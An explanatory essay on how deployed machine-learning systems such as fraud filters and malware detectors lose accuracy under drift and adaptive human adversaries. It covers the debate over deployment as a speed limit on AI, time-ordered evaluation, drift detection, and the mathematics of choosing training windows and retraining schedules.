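# When Deployment Experience Goes Stale: AI in Changing and Adversarial Environments

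## What deployment experience is and why it can lose its value

A payment-fraud filter is a machine-learning model that a bank or card company runs on every purchase before approving it. The filter receives a few facts, such as the amount, the merchant, the country and the time since the card's last use, and returns a score for how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The company blocks payments with a high score and lets the others through. Engineers train the model on past payments, when the company already knows whether each one was fraudulent.

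In a hypothetical example, such a filter stops 80 of every 100 fraudulent payments in its first month but only 55 nine months later, although its code hasn't changed. The model would still do as well on last year's payments as it did at launch. But the payments now coming in are different, so knowledge of the old ones is less useful.

A case's label is its true answer, here "fraud" or "genuine". Labels come late because a cardholder may notice a strange charge only on the monthly statement, and the company must then investigate the complaint. The label delay is the time between the filter's decision and the label's arrival. Retraining means fitting the model again on newer data and deploying the result. If every label took six weeks to arrive, a model retrained today would contain no information about the past month's frauds. Deployment experience is a broader term for whatever a system and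 its operators learn from real use, including data, outcomes and the fixes staff make after something has gone wrong.

Let x be the facts that the filter receives, y the label, and P_t(x, y) the probability of each combination at time t. The change in the payments is drift, which means that this distribution changes over time. Since P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) · P_t(y | x), drift can affect either factor. P_t(x) describes which payments turn up, and P_t(y | x) describes how often a payment with given features is fraud. When more customers start shopping abroad, P_t(x) changes. A model that already judges foreign purchases correctly loses little accuracy, but one that has seen only a few of them may do badly. When thieves begin to imitate ordinary grocery purchases, P_t(y | x) changes, and a payment with the same features as a harmless one in January is now often fraud. An environment is nonstationary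 if this relation between what a system receives and what is true changes over time, so no amount of January data can show what the relation will be in September.

### The speed-limit argument

Learning from real use is central to a dispute about how quickly AI will change the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this change will be slow. They distinguish three processes that each move at their own speed: progress in methods, such as a new kind of language model; the building of applications, which are products that use a method; and adoption, the decision of a person or firm to use a product. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast.

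Narayanan and Kapoor's main illustration compares two learning loops. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop: better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. That loop took more than two decades. Losing a million games of chess harms no one, but a driving error can kill, so developers could make each round of driving only somewhat more ambitious than the last. The two decades don't cleanly measure how long feedback takes, however. Inadequate hardware long held back neural networks, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, and some of the waiting must have been for better methods.

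They add reasons why a developer cannot simply run many such loops at once. Much of what an organisation knows has never been written down, so a model cannot read it. The loop may therefore have to run separately in each sector or, for complex tasks, in each organisation. Firms and patients may refuse to share sensitive records. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies will not let AI developers scale up at will.

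In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank with the same title as the essay, Narayanan wrote, "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." He was more careful in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He allowed that a system could learn to handle rare cases without programmers writing a rule for each, but held that the learning will often have to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. He also named evidence that would count against his view, such as strong transfer of skill from games to open-ended work, or truly convincing simulations. Steve Newman concluded in *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that Narayanan and his co-author reviewed in draft, that each round of progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one.

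The essay also describes delays that would exist even for a system with nothing left to learn. Regulators take time to approve medical devices. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines, and the full productivity benefits took decades to arrive. The speed limit that concerns deployment experience is narrower. It is the bound that the pace of real-world feedback puts on how fast AI can become useful in a domain. Whether this limit will hold for more capable systems is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts disagree about how long deployment will lag. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents the case for fast diffusion, whose proponents expect AI to learn on the job and clear its own obstacles.

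### Experience that lasts and experience that wears out

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not require the world to change. Their examples concern systems that have yet to learn enough about the world, even if it stays the same. Driving data accumulate over the two decades, and nothing in the account suggests that the early miles become less useful. Their most detailed case of failure is a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a hospital software company. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The cause was a design error, as one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis that the tool was supposed to predict. This error would have made the tool fail from its first day, even in a hospital where nothing changed.

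On phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that email scanning and browser protections evolved over decades until they worked against human attackers, and they expect improved versions to work against attackers who use AI. Defenders gained that experience from adaptive enemies, yet the essay treats it as keeping its value. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan went further and doubted that "running a successful company" is a fixed skill at all, because success means having an edge over rivals, who can use the same AI. Cotra compared this to a Red Queen's race, in which one runs to stay in place. Her example was that once AI can resolve a certain type of software issue, people hand it every issue of that type, and only the issues it cannot resolve are left. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up to the essay, says that strong competition in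 law and scientific research turns AI's productivity gains into arms races. People also try to evade automated filters on social media. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a chapter about social media in their 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, and Justin Hendrix raised the subject with them in an interview for Tech Policy Press, but the essay does not use it in its case about speed.

So the claim that deployed systems lose what they have learned, and that this loss slows AI down, extends the argument. It needs its own evidence and changes what the argument implies.

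If experience lasts, an operator builds up a stock of it once. If experience wears out, the operator has to keep replacing it, much as a firm replaces machinery. A simple formula covers both possibilities. Let E_t be the value of the stock in month t, g the new experience that arrives each month, and d the share of the old stock that loses its value in a month:

E_{t+1} = (1 − d) · E_t + g

Suppose the card company gathers one million labelled payments a month. With d = 0, it has 24 million after two years, and the total keeps growing. With d = 0.1, its stock is worth about 9.2 million fresh payments after two years and can never exceed g/d, which is 10 million. If the supply of labels then stopped, the stock would lose half its value in under seven months.

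The effect of slow feedback therefore depends on whether experience lasts. If it does, halving the monthly supply doubles the time the company needs to build any given stock, but the company can still reach it. If experience wears out at a tenth a month, halving the supply also lowers the ceiling to 5 million, so the company can't reach some levels of skill while the supply stays low.

When experience goes stale, whoever is already running a system loses some of its advantage, which makes it easier for latecomers to catch up. A competitor who starts two years behind, with the same monthly supply, never closes the 24-million gap if experience lasts. But if a tenth of that experience expires every month, the competitor reaches half of the maximum stock within seven months.

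Treating d as constant is a simplification, because different parts of deployment experience lose their value at different rates. A fix to software that misread merchant codes stays useful for years, while a list of stolen card numbers may be useless in weeks. d may also change when the operator improves the system, depending on why the environment is changing.

### Three sources of change

Some changes would have happened even if nobody had deployed anything. When the Covid-19 pandemic closed shops in 2020, people who had always paid at a till began ordering online, regardless of which fraud filters were in use. A filter that had learned to treat a sudden run of online orders as a sign of a stolen card would have refused many honest customers.

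Other changes occur because people react in ordinary ways to what a system tells them. For example, a navigation app predicts that a side road will be quick and recommends it. Enough drivers take the advice that the road fills up, so the app's own recommendation makes its prediction false, though nobody meant the app any harm. Researchers use the term performativity for a deployed model's effect on the data it later receives.

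Deployment experience can also lose its value because people work against the system or compete with it. A thief whose payments keep failing tries smaller amounts, other merchants or another time of day until one goes through. An adaptive opponent is a person or group that changes behaviour in this way to defeat a deployed system. Rival traders are a milder case, since they want only profit and may not know that a competing trading model exists. If the model finds that a share tends to rise on Mondays, others who find the same pattern will buy on Friday, and the rise will disappear just as it would if they had set out to remove it.

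Each situation calls for different remedies. After a change such as the pandemic, an operator can usefully obtain new labels quickly and retrain. The change isn't aimed at the filter's weak spots, and improving the model doesn't provoke another change. The operator can also test a retraining schedule by replaying old data in chronological order, and the result will be a fair guide if the data includes similar upheavals.

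That test misleads the maker of the navigation app because the maker's records from before the launch describe drivers who had received no advice. Retraining alone might only move the jam back and forth between two roads. But the maker controls one of the causes of the traffic, whereas banks had no control over the pandemic. The maker can divide drivers between the roads, or give a new recommendation to a small share of them and measure what happens before giving it to everyone.

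Testing a fraud filter on old fraud measures it against thieves who had never encountered it, and the newest labels describe a method that thieves may already be abandoning. Average accuracy is also a poor guide, because a filter can be right about 99 payments in 100 and still fail if thieves switch to the kind of payment it gets wrong. The operator has to anticipate how thieves will respond and consider which evasions would take them the most money or effort, how much to reveal about the rules, and whether to vary the checks so that nobody can map them by trial and error. An investment firm has fewer options against rival traders, because it cannot refuse their orders as a bank refuses a payment. It can keep its methods secret and continue looking for new patterns.

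All of these causes may have contributed to the filter's fall from 80 to 55, and telling them apart requires details that the total doesn't include. If other card companies with different filters see the same fall in the same week, an outside event is the most likely explanation, although a gang can also hit several companies at once. If honest customers have moved to another card after a run of wrong refusals, the filter has changed which payments it receives. If the company adds an extra check at 500 euros and the missed frauds cluster at 490, somebody has probably found the threshold. Retraining on those payments will teach the model to flag payments of 490 euros, but the thieves can then try 390.

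## Measuring how fast a deployed system's experience ages

Before launching a fraud filter, engineers can estimate how fast it will age. They train it on payments up to some past date, test it on payments made after that date, and repeat this for other dates. Many published tests instead use a random split, in which researchers shuffle all their cases, train on most of them and test on the rest. A system may then be trained on cases from December and tested on cases from the previous January.

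A random split leaks information about future attacks into the training data because attacks come in families. A malware author releases many variants of one program, and shuffling will probably put at least one of them in the training data, which makes any variants in the test data easy to recognise. When a new family appears after launch, the training data contain none of its variants.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. It scored two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, by F1, which combines recall (the share of malicious apps that a detector flags) with precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious). With the apps split randomly into training and test sets, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the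 next two years, the detectors scored 0.58 and 0.32. Some of the drop may come from the smaller training set, since the random splits drew on all three years.

Testing in time order can also change which detector looks best. On random splits, DREBIN and a neural network did about equally well. On later apps, DREBIN was ahead for the first few months, but the neural network averaged higher over two years (0.64 against 0.58). A company that retrains every quarter might therefore choose DREBIN, while one that rarely retrains should prefer the network.

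Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test:

- Every training case must be older than every test case.
- Harmful and harmless cases must come from the same period. Otherwise a model can score well by telling old apps from new ones.
- The test must contain harmful cases at their real rate. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious, which left few harmless apps to flag by mistake.

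If labels take six weeks to arrive, the engineers must also withhold the last six weeks of labels from each simulated training run, or the test will overstate how well the filter performs.

A pretrained component can expose a model to information from the future even when the model's own training data predates the test data. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on all data up to a given period and tested them on every other period. One task was to classify scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025 by subject. Most of the models lost only about three points on later abstracts, but they all relied on pretrained language models such as RoBERTa, which dates from 2019. A classifier with a 2010 cutoff was therefore using a component trained on later text. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the small loss to vocabulary already covered in pretraining.

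### Fitting a half-life

A model's age is the time since its last training. Plotting performance against age gives an ageing curve, which an engineer can summarise as a half-life. Suppose a filter's recall is 90% at launch and 72% three months later. Under exponential decay, recall loses the same fraction of its value every month, so with half-life h:

R(t) = R(0) · 2^(−t/h)

h = t · ln 2 / ln(R(0)/R(t)) = 3 · 0.693 / ln(90/72) ≈ 9.3 months

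Recall would then be 45% after 9.3 months and 37% after a year.

Two measurements cannot show that recall decays exponentially. A straight line through the same points puts recall at 18% after a year. Some frauds may also be so crude that the filter will always catch them. If these make up 40% of all fraud, only the other 50 points of recall can decay. Their half-life is 4.7 months, but total recall after a year is still 48%. Small samples add uncertainty. If each measurement used 200 confirmed frauds, the 95% range for the 9.3-month half-life runs from about 6.5 to 17 months. The half-life of recall also differs from that of the data, because halving the useful data would not halve the amount of fraud the filter catches.

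An exponential curve doesn't fit when a single new tactic causes the loss. Suppose recall stays at 90% for ten weeks, until thieves find a disguise that the filter never detects and soon use it for a fifth of all fraud. Recall then drops to 72% and stays there. A half-life fitted to the two endpoints would wrongly predict further decline. In such cases, the operator learns more from recording how often these drops happen and how large they are.

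Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found both gradual and sudden decline. One neural network stayed accurate for a year and then suddenly got worse, while a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data. For some other models, the typical error changed little but the spread of errors widened, which a curve of averages would not show.

A falling curve may also mean that the task has become harder for every model, old or new. To separate this from ageing, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, compared each old model with a fresh one on patients from the same year. Their measure uses AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing:

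ageing loss = (AUC_fresh − AUC_old) / (AUC_fresh − 0.5)

If guessing scores 0.50, a fresh model 0.80 and an old one 0.77, the old model has lost 10% of its advantage over guessing. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) similarly compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month, and shows the gap between them widening.

### How fast models have aged in practice

Vela and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They applied four standard kinds of model to 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, air travel and finance, and simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data before a random launch date and tested it a random time later. Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset. However, 26 of the 32 datasets covered US airports or large US stocks, so they are far from independent. They also excluded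 data with abrupt changes, so the study can't show how often sudden shocks ruin a model.

Xiong and colleagues studied models that predict suicide attempts from the health records of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Models trained on all the data available at the time lost 5.1% of their advantage over guessing after two years and 12.1% after eight. If the decay were exponential, these losses would imply half-lives of about 26 and 43 years respectively, so the loss seems to slow with age, though the two averages cover different sets of years, which may explain part of the gap. Models trained on a single year's data lost more than 17% after eight years, while the researchers' own method, designed for a range of plausible future changes, lost 7.7%. These figures come from fairly simple statistical models in one hospital group, though the new method also did better in the short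 term when tested on patients at Duke University's hospitals.

Holzinger and Colletti found that the most accurate models can age fastest. On American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, their best image networks identified the sitter's sex with almost 93% accuracy in the period they were trained on, but only 79% in later years. A much cruder network fell from 69% to 62%. The later portraits could be decades newer than the training data, so these drops are not annual rates. Larger networks also tended to lose more accuracy than smaller ones of the same kind, so size may explain part of the pattern. Holzinger and Colletti ran no significance tests.

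Of these datasets, only the stock prices involved people with a reason to make the model fail, so their slow decay is a poor guide to fraud or malware. *TESSERACT* shows a much larger loss within two years, although its F1 scores aren't directly comparable with AUC. An extended 2024 version reports that malware classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even when researchers retrain them.

### Detecting ageing while the system runs

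After launch, the operator needs an alarm. A common choice is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed so that users need not guess in advance how fast their data will change. It works on any stream of numbers. For a fraud filter, the number could be 1 for each confirmed fraud that got through and 0 for each one the filter stopped. The procedure is:

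1. Add the newest number to a window of recent ones.
2. Try every way of cutting the window into an older part and a newer part, and compare the two averages.
3. Check whether any difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on a sensitivity setting and on the lengths of the two parts, n₀ and n₁.
4. If a difference is too large, signal drift and discard the older part. Otherwise keep the whole window and let it grow.

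ADWIN uses the harmonic mean of the two lengths, m = 2/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), as *A Sysmon Incremental Learning System for Ransomware Analysis and Detection* (2025) sets out. With 1,000 old cases and 50 new ones, m is only 95. A long history therefore cannot make up for a shortage of new cases, and ADWIN needs a fair number of new cases before it can signal a modest change. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on how often ADWIN raises false alarms and misses real changes.

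*ROSFD* (Yelleti, 2025) used ADWIN and two other drift detectors to decide when to retrain fraud models on streaming data. ADWIN did best, and retraining only after an alarm meant far fewer retrainings with little loss of AUC. But a detector that tracks errors needs labels. The ransomware system's data arrive already labelled. If fraud labels arrived six weeks late, ADWIN could not react to a new kind of fraud for at least six weeks.

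Detectors that use only the inputs avoid this wait. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) gives the example of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which here could compare the distribution of this week's payment amounts with that in the training data and raise an alarm the same day. Some alarms will be needless, since Vela and colleagues found models whose errors barely changed for years while their data drifted.

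Input detectors can also miss a change in P(y | x), such as the one that occurs when thieves imitate ordinary shoppers. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) shows in simulations that such a change can reduce accuracy while the distribution of inputs stays the same. *FMMO* (2026) argues that no single monitor is adequate and proposes combining checks on performance, inputs and the features that drive a model's predictions. Like the input check, the feature check needs no labels but can't detect a change in P(y | x) alone, because the explanations of a model's predictions won't change if neither the model nor the distribution of inputs has changed. Only labels can reveal such a change, so the operator has to pay to get some quickly, for example by having investigators check a small random sample of payments within days.

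### Finding out whether the model caused the change

One way to find the cause of an alarm is a staggered rollout, in which the operator launches the system in some places first and uses the rest as a comparison group. Suppose a card company switches on a new filter in ten of its twenty regions, chosen at random. Over three months, payments just below 500 euros rise from 10% to 25% of fraud in those regions and from 10% to 14% in the rest. The share rose 4 points without the filter, so the filter accounts for about 11 of the 15 points. This estimate is too low if thieves who learned to stay below 500 euros in the first ten regions also did so in the others. Thieves can also distort the comparison by moving to the unprotected regions.

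Without random assignment, a model's influence on decisions can make it look worse than it is. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments that keep some high-risk patients from returning, a smaller share of the model's warnings come true, even if every warning was justified. The paper compares adjusting statistically for the doctors' decisions with assigning follow-up appointments at random. Randomising gives cleaner evidence but leaves some high-risk patients without an appointment.

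Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, devised a test for performative drift in data streams, meaning change caused by a model's own predictions. The test replaces the model's predictions with an artificial pattern. It divides one feature, such as the payment amount, into bands and predicts "fraud" in one band and "genuine" in the next, regardless of the true label. After a fixed number of cases, usually 1,000 in the experiments, it swaps the two predictions. If predictions influence which cases arrive, the mix of cases should shift after each swap, whereas changes from outside causes would not be expected to follow that schedule. The test measures the shift between the first and last 100 cases of each period, then checks statistically whether correctly and incorrectly predicted cases changed differently.

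The researchers tried this on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. In one set of runs, cases became rarer after receiving a particular prediction, much as thieves might abandon a method that the filter blocks. The test detected the effect in 4% of runs at the weakest setting, 50% when the effect was ten times stronger, and at least 94% at the two strongest settings. Across all the experiments, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs that had no such effect. The researchers call this low, but it is far above the 1% expected at their significance level. ADWIN, paired with a simple model, detected all except the weakest effects more reliably, but it cannot distinguish performative drift from other drift.

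The researchers knew of no real dataset with confirmed performative drift, so they added artificial feedback to three existing ones. The test worked almost perfectly on water-quality and loan data, except at the weakest setting. It failed at every setting on credit-card data, in which only 0.172% of payments were fraudulent. Even if it had worked there, running it would require a card company to let some known frauds through and refuse some honest customers. The company would also have to run the test early, because it finds nothing once the population has finished adapting to the model.

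A prediction can also change the outcome of the very case it concerns, as when a refused loan pushes an applicant into bankruptcy. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, test for this before deployment by giving each case a prediction at random and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome has probability a after one prediction and b after the other, their estimate of the cases needed in each group, at the 5% significance level, is:

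N = 3.841 · [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 98 cases per group, while detecting a rise from 10% to 11% takes about 7,200. The formula gives the sample size at which the expected result only just reaches significance, so a test of that size would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires roughly twice as many cases.

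Gower-Winter and Krempl also applied the method to records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random positions on the page. Position affected clicks in the men's data but had no detectable effect in the women's. The effect in the men's data was so small that the method detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000 cases. Clicks are recorded immediately, but the method makes no allowance for outcomes that arrive late. A lender whose loans take two years to fail would have to wait that long for a full answer or judge from the early failures alone.

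## Choosing how much past data to keep and how often to retrain

An operator who knows roughly how fast a fraud filter ages still has to decide how much past data to train the next version on, and when to train it. A filter trained only on last week's payments will learn coincidental patterns, because one week contains few frauds. Five years of payments contain plenty of frauds, but most used methods that thieves have since dropped.

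Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, express this trade-off as a bound on a model's error. Suppose the operator trains on the r most recent labelled examples, called the window. Let v be the complexity of the kind of model in use, and let D be the drift per example, meaning the most that any such model's error rate can change between one example and the next. Leaving out constants:

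error ≤ √(v/r) + r · D

The first term is the statistical error, which comes from the limited sample and shrinks as the window grows. The second is the drift error, which arises because the oldest example in the window is about r steps old, and error rates may have moved by up to r · D since then.

The complexity v is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models of this kind can sort into two classes in every possible way. For a linear rule, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, v is the number of inputs plus one. "Error" here means the trained model's error rate on today's data minus the error rate of the best model of the same kind on that data.

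### The best window and the error floor

The total is smallest where a slightly longer window would add as much drift error as it removes statistical error. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives D = ½ · √v · r^(−3/2), and therefore:

r = (v/(4D²))^(1/3)

At this window the statistical error is (2vD)^(1/3) and the drift error is half that, so together:

error ≈ 1.89 · (vD)^(1/3)

Take a linear filter with nine inputs, so that v = 10. It judges 10,000 suspicious payments a day, about half of them fraudulent, and the company learns the true answer for 1,000 of them. If the error rate of any such filter can shift by up to 0.001 a day, which is a tenth of a percentage point, then D = 0.000001. The company should keep about 13,600 examples, for an error near 0.041. Other windows give these values:

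| Labels kept | Days covered | Statistical error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 6,800 | 6.8 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| 13,600 | 13.6 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 27,200 | 27.2 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.046 |
| 365,000 | 365 | 0.005 | 0.365 | 0.370 |

A training window half or twice as long as the best one does only about half a percentage point worse, but training on a whole year of data is far worse than training on a single day.

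The error floor, the error that remains under continuing drift no matter how long the company collects data, is 0.041. Without drift, the same filter would reach an error of 0.005 after a year and keep improving.

A faster supply of labels lowers the floor, but slowly. With 10,000 labels a day, the same daily change is spread over ten times as many examples, so D falls to 0.0000001. The best window then holds 63,000 examples, about six days of data, and the error falls by a little more than half, to 0.019. Because the floor depends on the cube root of D, halving it takes eight times as many labels, whereas halving the error without drift would take only four times as many.

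The floor also rises with the complexity of the model. A linear filter with 79 inputs has v = 80 and a floor of 0.081, twice that of the simpler filter. By this bound, the larger filter is better only if its extra inputs lower the best achievable error rate by more than four percentage points.

These figures ignore constants, which can be large in the proofs, so 0.041 is an illustration, not a forecast for a real filter. The ratios between the floors are more reliable, because changing the constants multiplies every floor by the same factor.

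### What "worst case" leaves open

Mazzetto and Upfal credit the (vD)^(1/3) rate to a 1998 paper by Philip Long and report that it is tight, meaning that if an operator knows only that each step's drift is at most D, no training method can guarantee a rate more than a constant factor better. They also prove a more general limit by constructing, for any method, a sequence of changes on which its error reaches the bound, up to a constant factor, with probability at least one in eight.

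For any given method, some environments are this bad, but a particular company's environment may not be. In one of Mazzetto and Upfal's examples, two narrow bands of inputs take turns having their labels reversed. Something changes at every step, but the past is never further than D from the present, so old examples stay useful. With enough of them, the error falls towards D, which would be 0.000001 in the fraud example. The floor on the error therefore depends on how far the past has moved from the present, and the drift per step only limits how fast that distance can grow. Mazzetto and Upfal also cite specialised methods for drift that keeps to one direction and for changes that happen rarely.

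The statistical term can also overstate the error. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) studies a simpler task, estimating how often each of k categories occurs, such as each product in an online shop. With a window of r samples, the worst-case statistical error is √(k/r), which is accurate if customers buy all products about equally often. If almost all purchases fall on 20 of 1,000 products, the error is about seven times smaller, and a shorter window is enough.

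Results on real data can also be worse than the bound suggests, because the bound assumes the examples are independent. If one gang makes 500 nearly identical payments, the filter learns much less from them than from 500 unrelated frauds.

### What late labels add

If labels take L days to arrive, even the newest example in the window is L days old. With drift d per day, this delay adds a term, L · d, to the bound. In the fraud example d is 0.001, so a 30-day delay adds about 0.03. This figure is calculated from the bound, not measured. The added term doesn't depend on the window length or the number of labels, so the best window stays the same and collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. The total rises from 0.041 to 0.071 with 1,000 labels a day, and from 0.019 to 0.049 with 10,000.

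Getting labels sooner can therefore help more than getting more of them. Cutting the delay from 30 days to 15 lowers the total by 0.015, about as much as quadrupling the number of labels. With a one-day delay, 200 labels a day give the same total as 1,000 a day with a 30-day delay, which strengthens the case for quick checks on a small sample.

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how late labels affect image classifiers that keep learning from a stream. On 39 million photos, a classifier that predicted each photo's location was right 20.2% of the time when labels arrived immediately, but only 11.7% when they arrived 100 steps late, with 128 photos in each step. About half of the loss came from the first 10 steps of delay, while going from 50 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, so even a short delay can do much of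 the damage. One explanation the paper discusses is that similar images arrive in bursts, which makes the latest labels unusually informative. Fraud campaigns often arrive in bursts too, so short delays may also matter for fraud detection.

More computing power recovered only part of the loss. Given the same computing budget, most existing techniques for learning from the newest, still unlabelled images did worse than waiting for the labels. Csaba and colleagues did better with a method that guesses each new image's label, looks up stored labelled images with that label, and trains mainly on those most similar to the new image. It recovered 87% to 100% of the lost accuracy on photos of landmarks, 16% to 33% on the location task, and almost nothing on school portraits.

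*DT-GOL* (Wang and You, 2026) uses the term "blind adaptation zone" for the period after a change when the arriving labels still describe the old pattern. Its method keeps one model that learns only from confirmed labels and a temporary one that also learns from labels guessed by clustering recent cases. The paper reports better accuracy than existing methods. But such guesses rely on similar cases still having similar labels. When thieves imitate ordinary grocery shopping, the old payments that most resemble the new frauds are honest ones, so the method would train the filter to let the frauds through.

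### Finding the window without knowing the drift

The window formula requires D, which an operator rarely knows. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm finds a window without estimating it:

1. Start with the most recent example.
2. Compare the current window with one twice as long, by finding the model whose error rate differs most between the two.
3. If that difference is no more than four times the statistical error expected for the shorter window, adopt the longer one and repeat.
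4. If the difference is larger, or the data run out, stop and keep the current window.

Doubling the window reduces the statistical error by a known amount. As long as the shorter and longer windows agree, the extra drift cannot outweigh that gain by much. A clear disagreement means that the older examples differ from the present. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting bound is within a constant factor of the best available, apart from a very slowly growing term. If nothing has drifted, the algorithm keeps at least half of the data and the error keeps falling towards zero.

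To make the comparison in step 2, the operator reverses the labels in the newer half of the long window, leaves the older half unchanged, and trains a model on both. If the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed, no model can do well on both halves, because a prediction that is right for one is wrong for the other. A model that does well on both is therefore evidence of drift. For many kinds of model, finding the best one exactly takes too much computation, and approximations weaken the guarantee.

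The constant factor matters in practice. In the fraud example, if drift always goes in one direction and sampling noise is ignored, the rule keeps enlarging the window until it holds 131,072 examples. That is almost ten times the best number and gives an error bound of 0.14 instead of 0.041. A lower threshold in step 3 would stop the rule sooner, but the proof would no longer apply. An operator can also test several windows on past data in chronological order and keep the one that does best on the payments that followed.

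Mazzetto's later algorithm estimates the statistical error from the data and compares each longer window with several shorter ones. It also works when new categories appear, such as when a shop changes its stock. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) applies the doubling rule to weak supervision, which infers labels by combining several unreliable sources.

### How often to retrain

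Retraining costs money for computing, checking and deployment, and waiting costs money because an older model makes more mistakes. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) calls the cost of waiting the staleness cost. It depends on which cases the model receives, so drift that affects only one type of payment adds nothing to it if nobody makes that type of payment.

Let C be the cost of one retraining, K the daily cost of one full unit of error, and d the extra error that a model acquires per day. If the operator retrains every τ days, the model's average age is τ/2 and its average extra error is d · τ/2. The daily cost is:

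C/τ + K · d · τ/2

The first part falls as τ grows and the second part rises. The sum is smallest where they are equal:

τ = √(2C/(Kd))

Suppose retraining costs 5,000 euros and a mistake costs 100 euros on average. With 10,000 payments a day, K, the daily cost of getting every payment wrong, is 1,000,000 euros. If d = 0.001, it is best to retrain about every 3.2 days, which brings the total cost to about 3,200 euros a day. The total would be 5,500 euros a day with daily retraining and about 4,200 with weekly retraining. Because of the square root, rough estimates are good enough. If d is four times smaller than the company believes, it will retrain twice as often as it should and pay 25% more than necessary.

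A 30-day label delay doesn't change this interval, because it adds the same error to every new version. But if that error is 0.03, it costs 30,000 euros a day, nearly ten times the combined cost of retraining and ageing. Spending money on faster labels would probably help more than improving the schedule.

*Prediction of GPU Failures Under Deep Learning Workloads* (2022) measured how retraining frequency affects a model that predicts which graphics processors will break down. With a 15-day window, retraining every three days gave about the same precision as retraining daily, but precision dropped significantly at intervals of five days or more. That comparison left out costs, so the similarity to 3.2 days is a coincidence.

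*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) treats each date as a separate decision. Its objective depends on the ratio α = C/K, which is 0.005 in the fraud example. They prove that the best schedule over T days contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L bounds how much one day's newer training data can change a model's error. If L is 0.001 and a retraining costs a million euros instead of 5,000, the limit over 30 days is below zero, so the company shouldn't retrain at all.

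One method forecasts the accuracy of present and future models from a few past ones, and retrains when the forecast cost of keeping the old model is higher than the cost of retraining. It had the lowest combined cost of errors and retraining on six of seven datasets. Drift detectors such as ADWIN did worse, partly because they don't account for cost. On Australian electricity prices, the best schedule in hindsight was never to retrain when retraining was expensive, and to retrain five or six times when it was cheap. ADWIN triggered about one retraining in each case.

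A fixed schedule can also beat alarms when the number of retrainings is limited. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports 3,933 simulations on artificial data, network attacks and loan defaults. On the artificial data, models that stayed fixed between retrainings were 70% accurate after a sudden change if they were retrained on a schedule, and about 61% if retraining was triggered by either ADWIN or a simple error threshold. Under gradual change, accuracy was 71% with the schedule, 61% with the threshold and 55% with ADWIN. Random noise before the change triggered most of the threshold's retrainings, and ADWIN often missed gradual change. Yelleti's more favourable results for ADWIN on fraud streams suggest that this ranking depends on the data. But when Dasari tried ADWIN on another set of fraud data, false alarms used up all the retrainings in 51 of 54 settings.

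Retraining also takes time. Dasari did not let a new retraining begin while another was in progress. When each retraining took 520 steps and one was scheduled every 500, the system skipped every second one. If the card company needs four days to train and approve a filter, it cannot follow a 3.2-day schedule.

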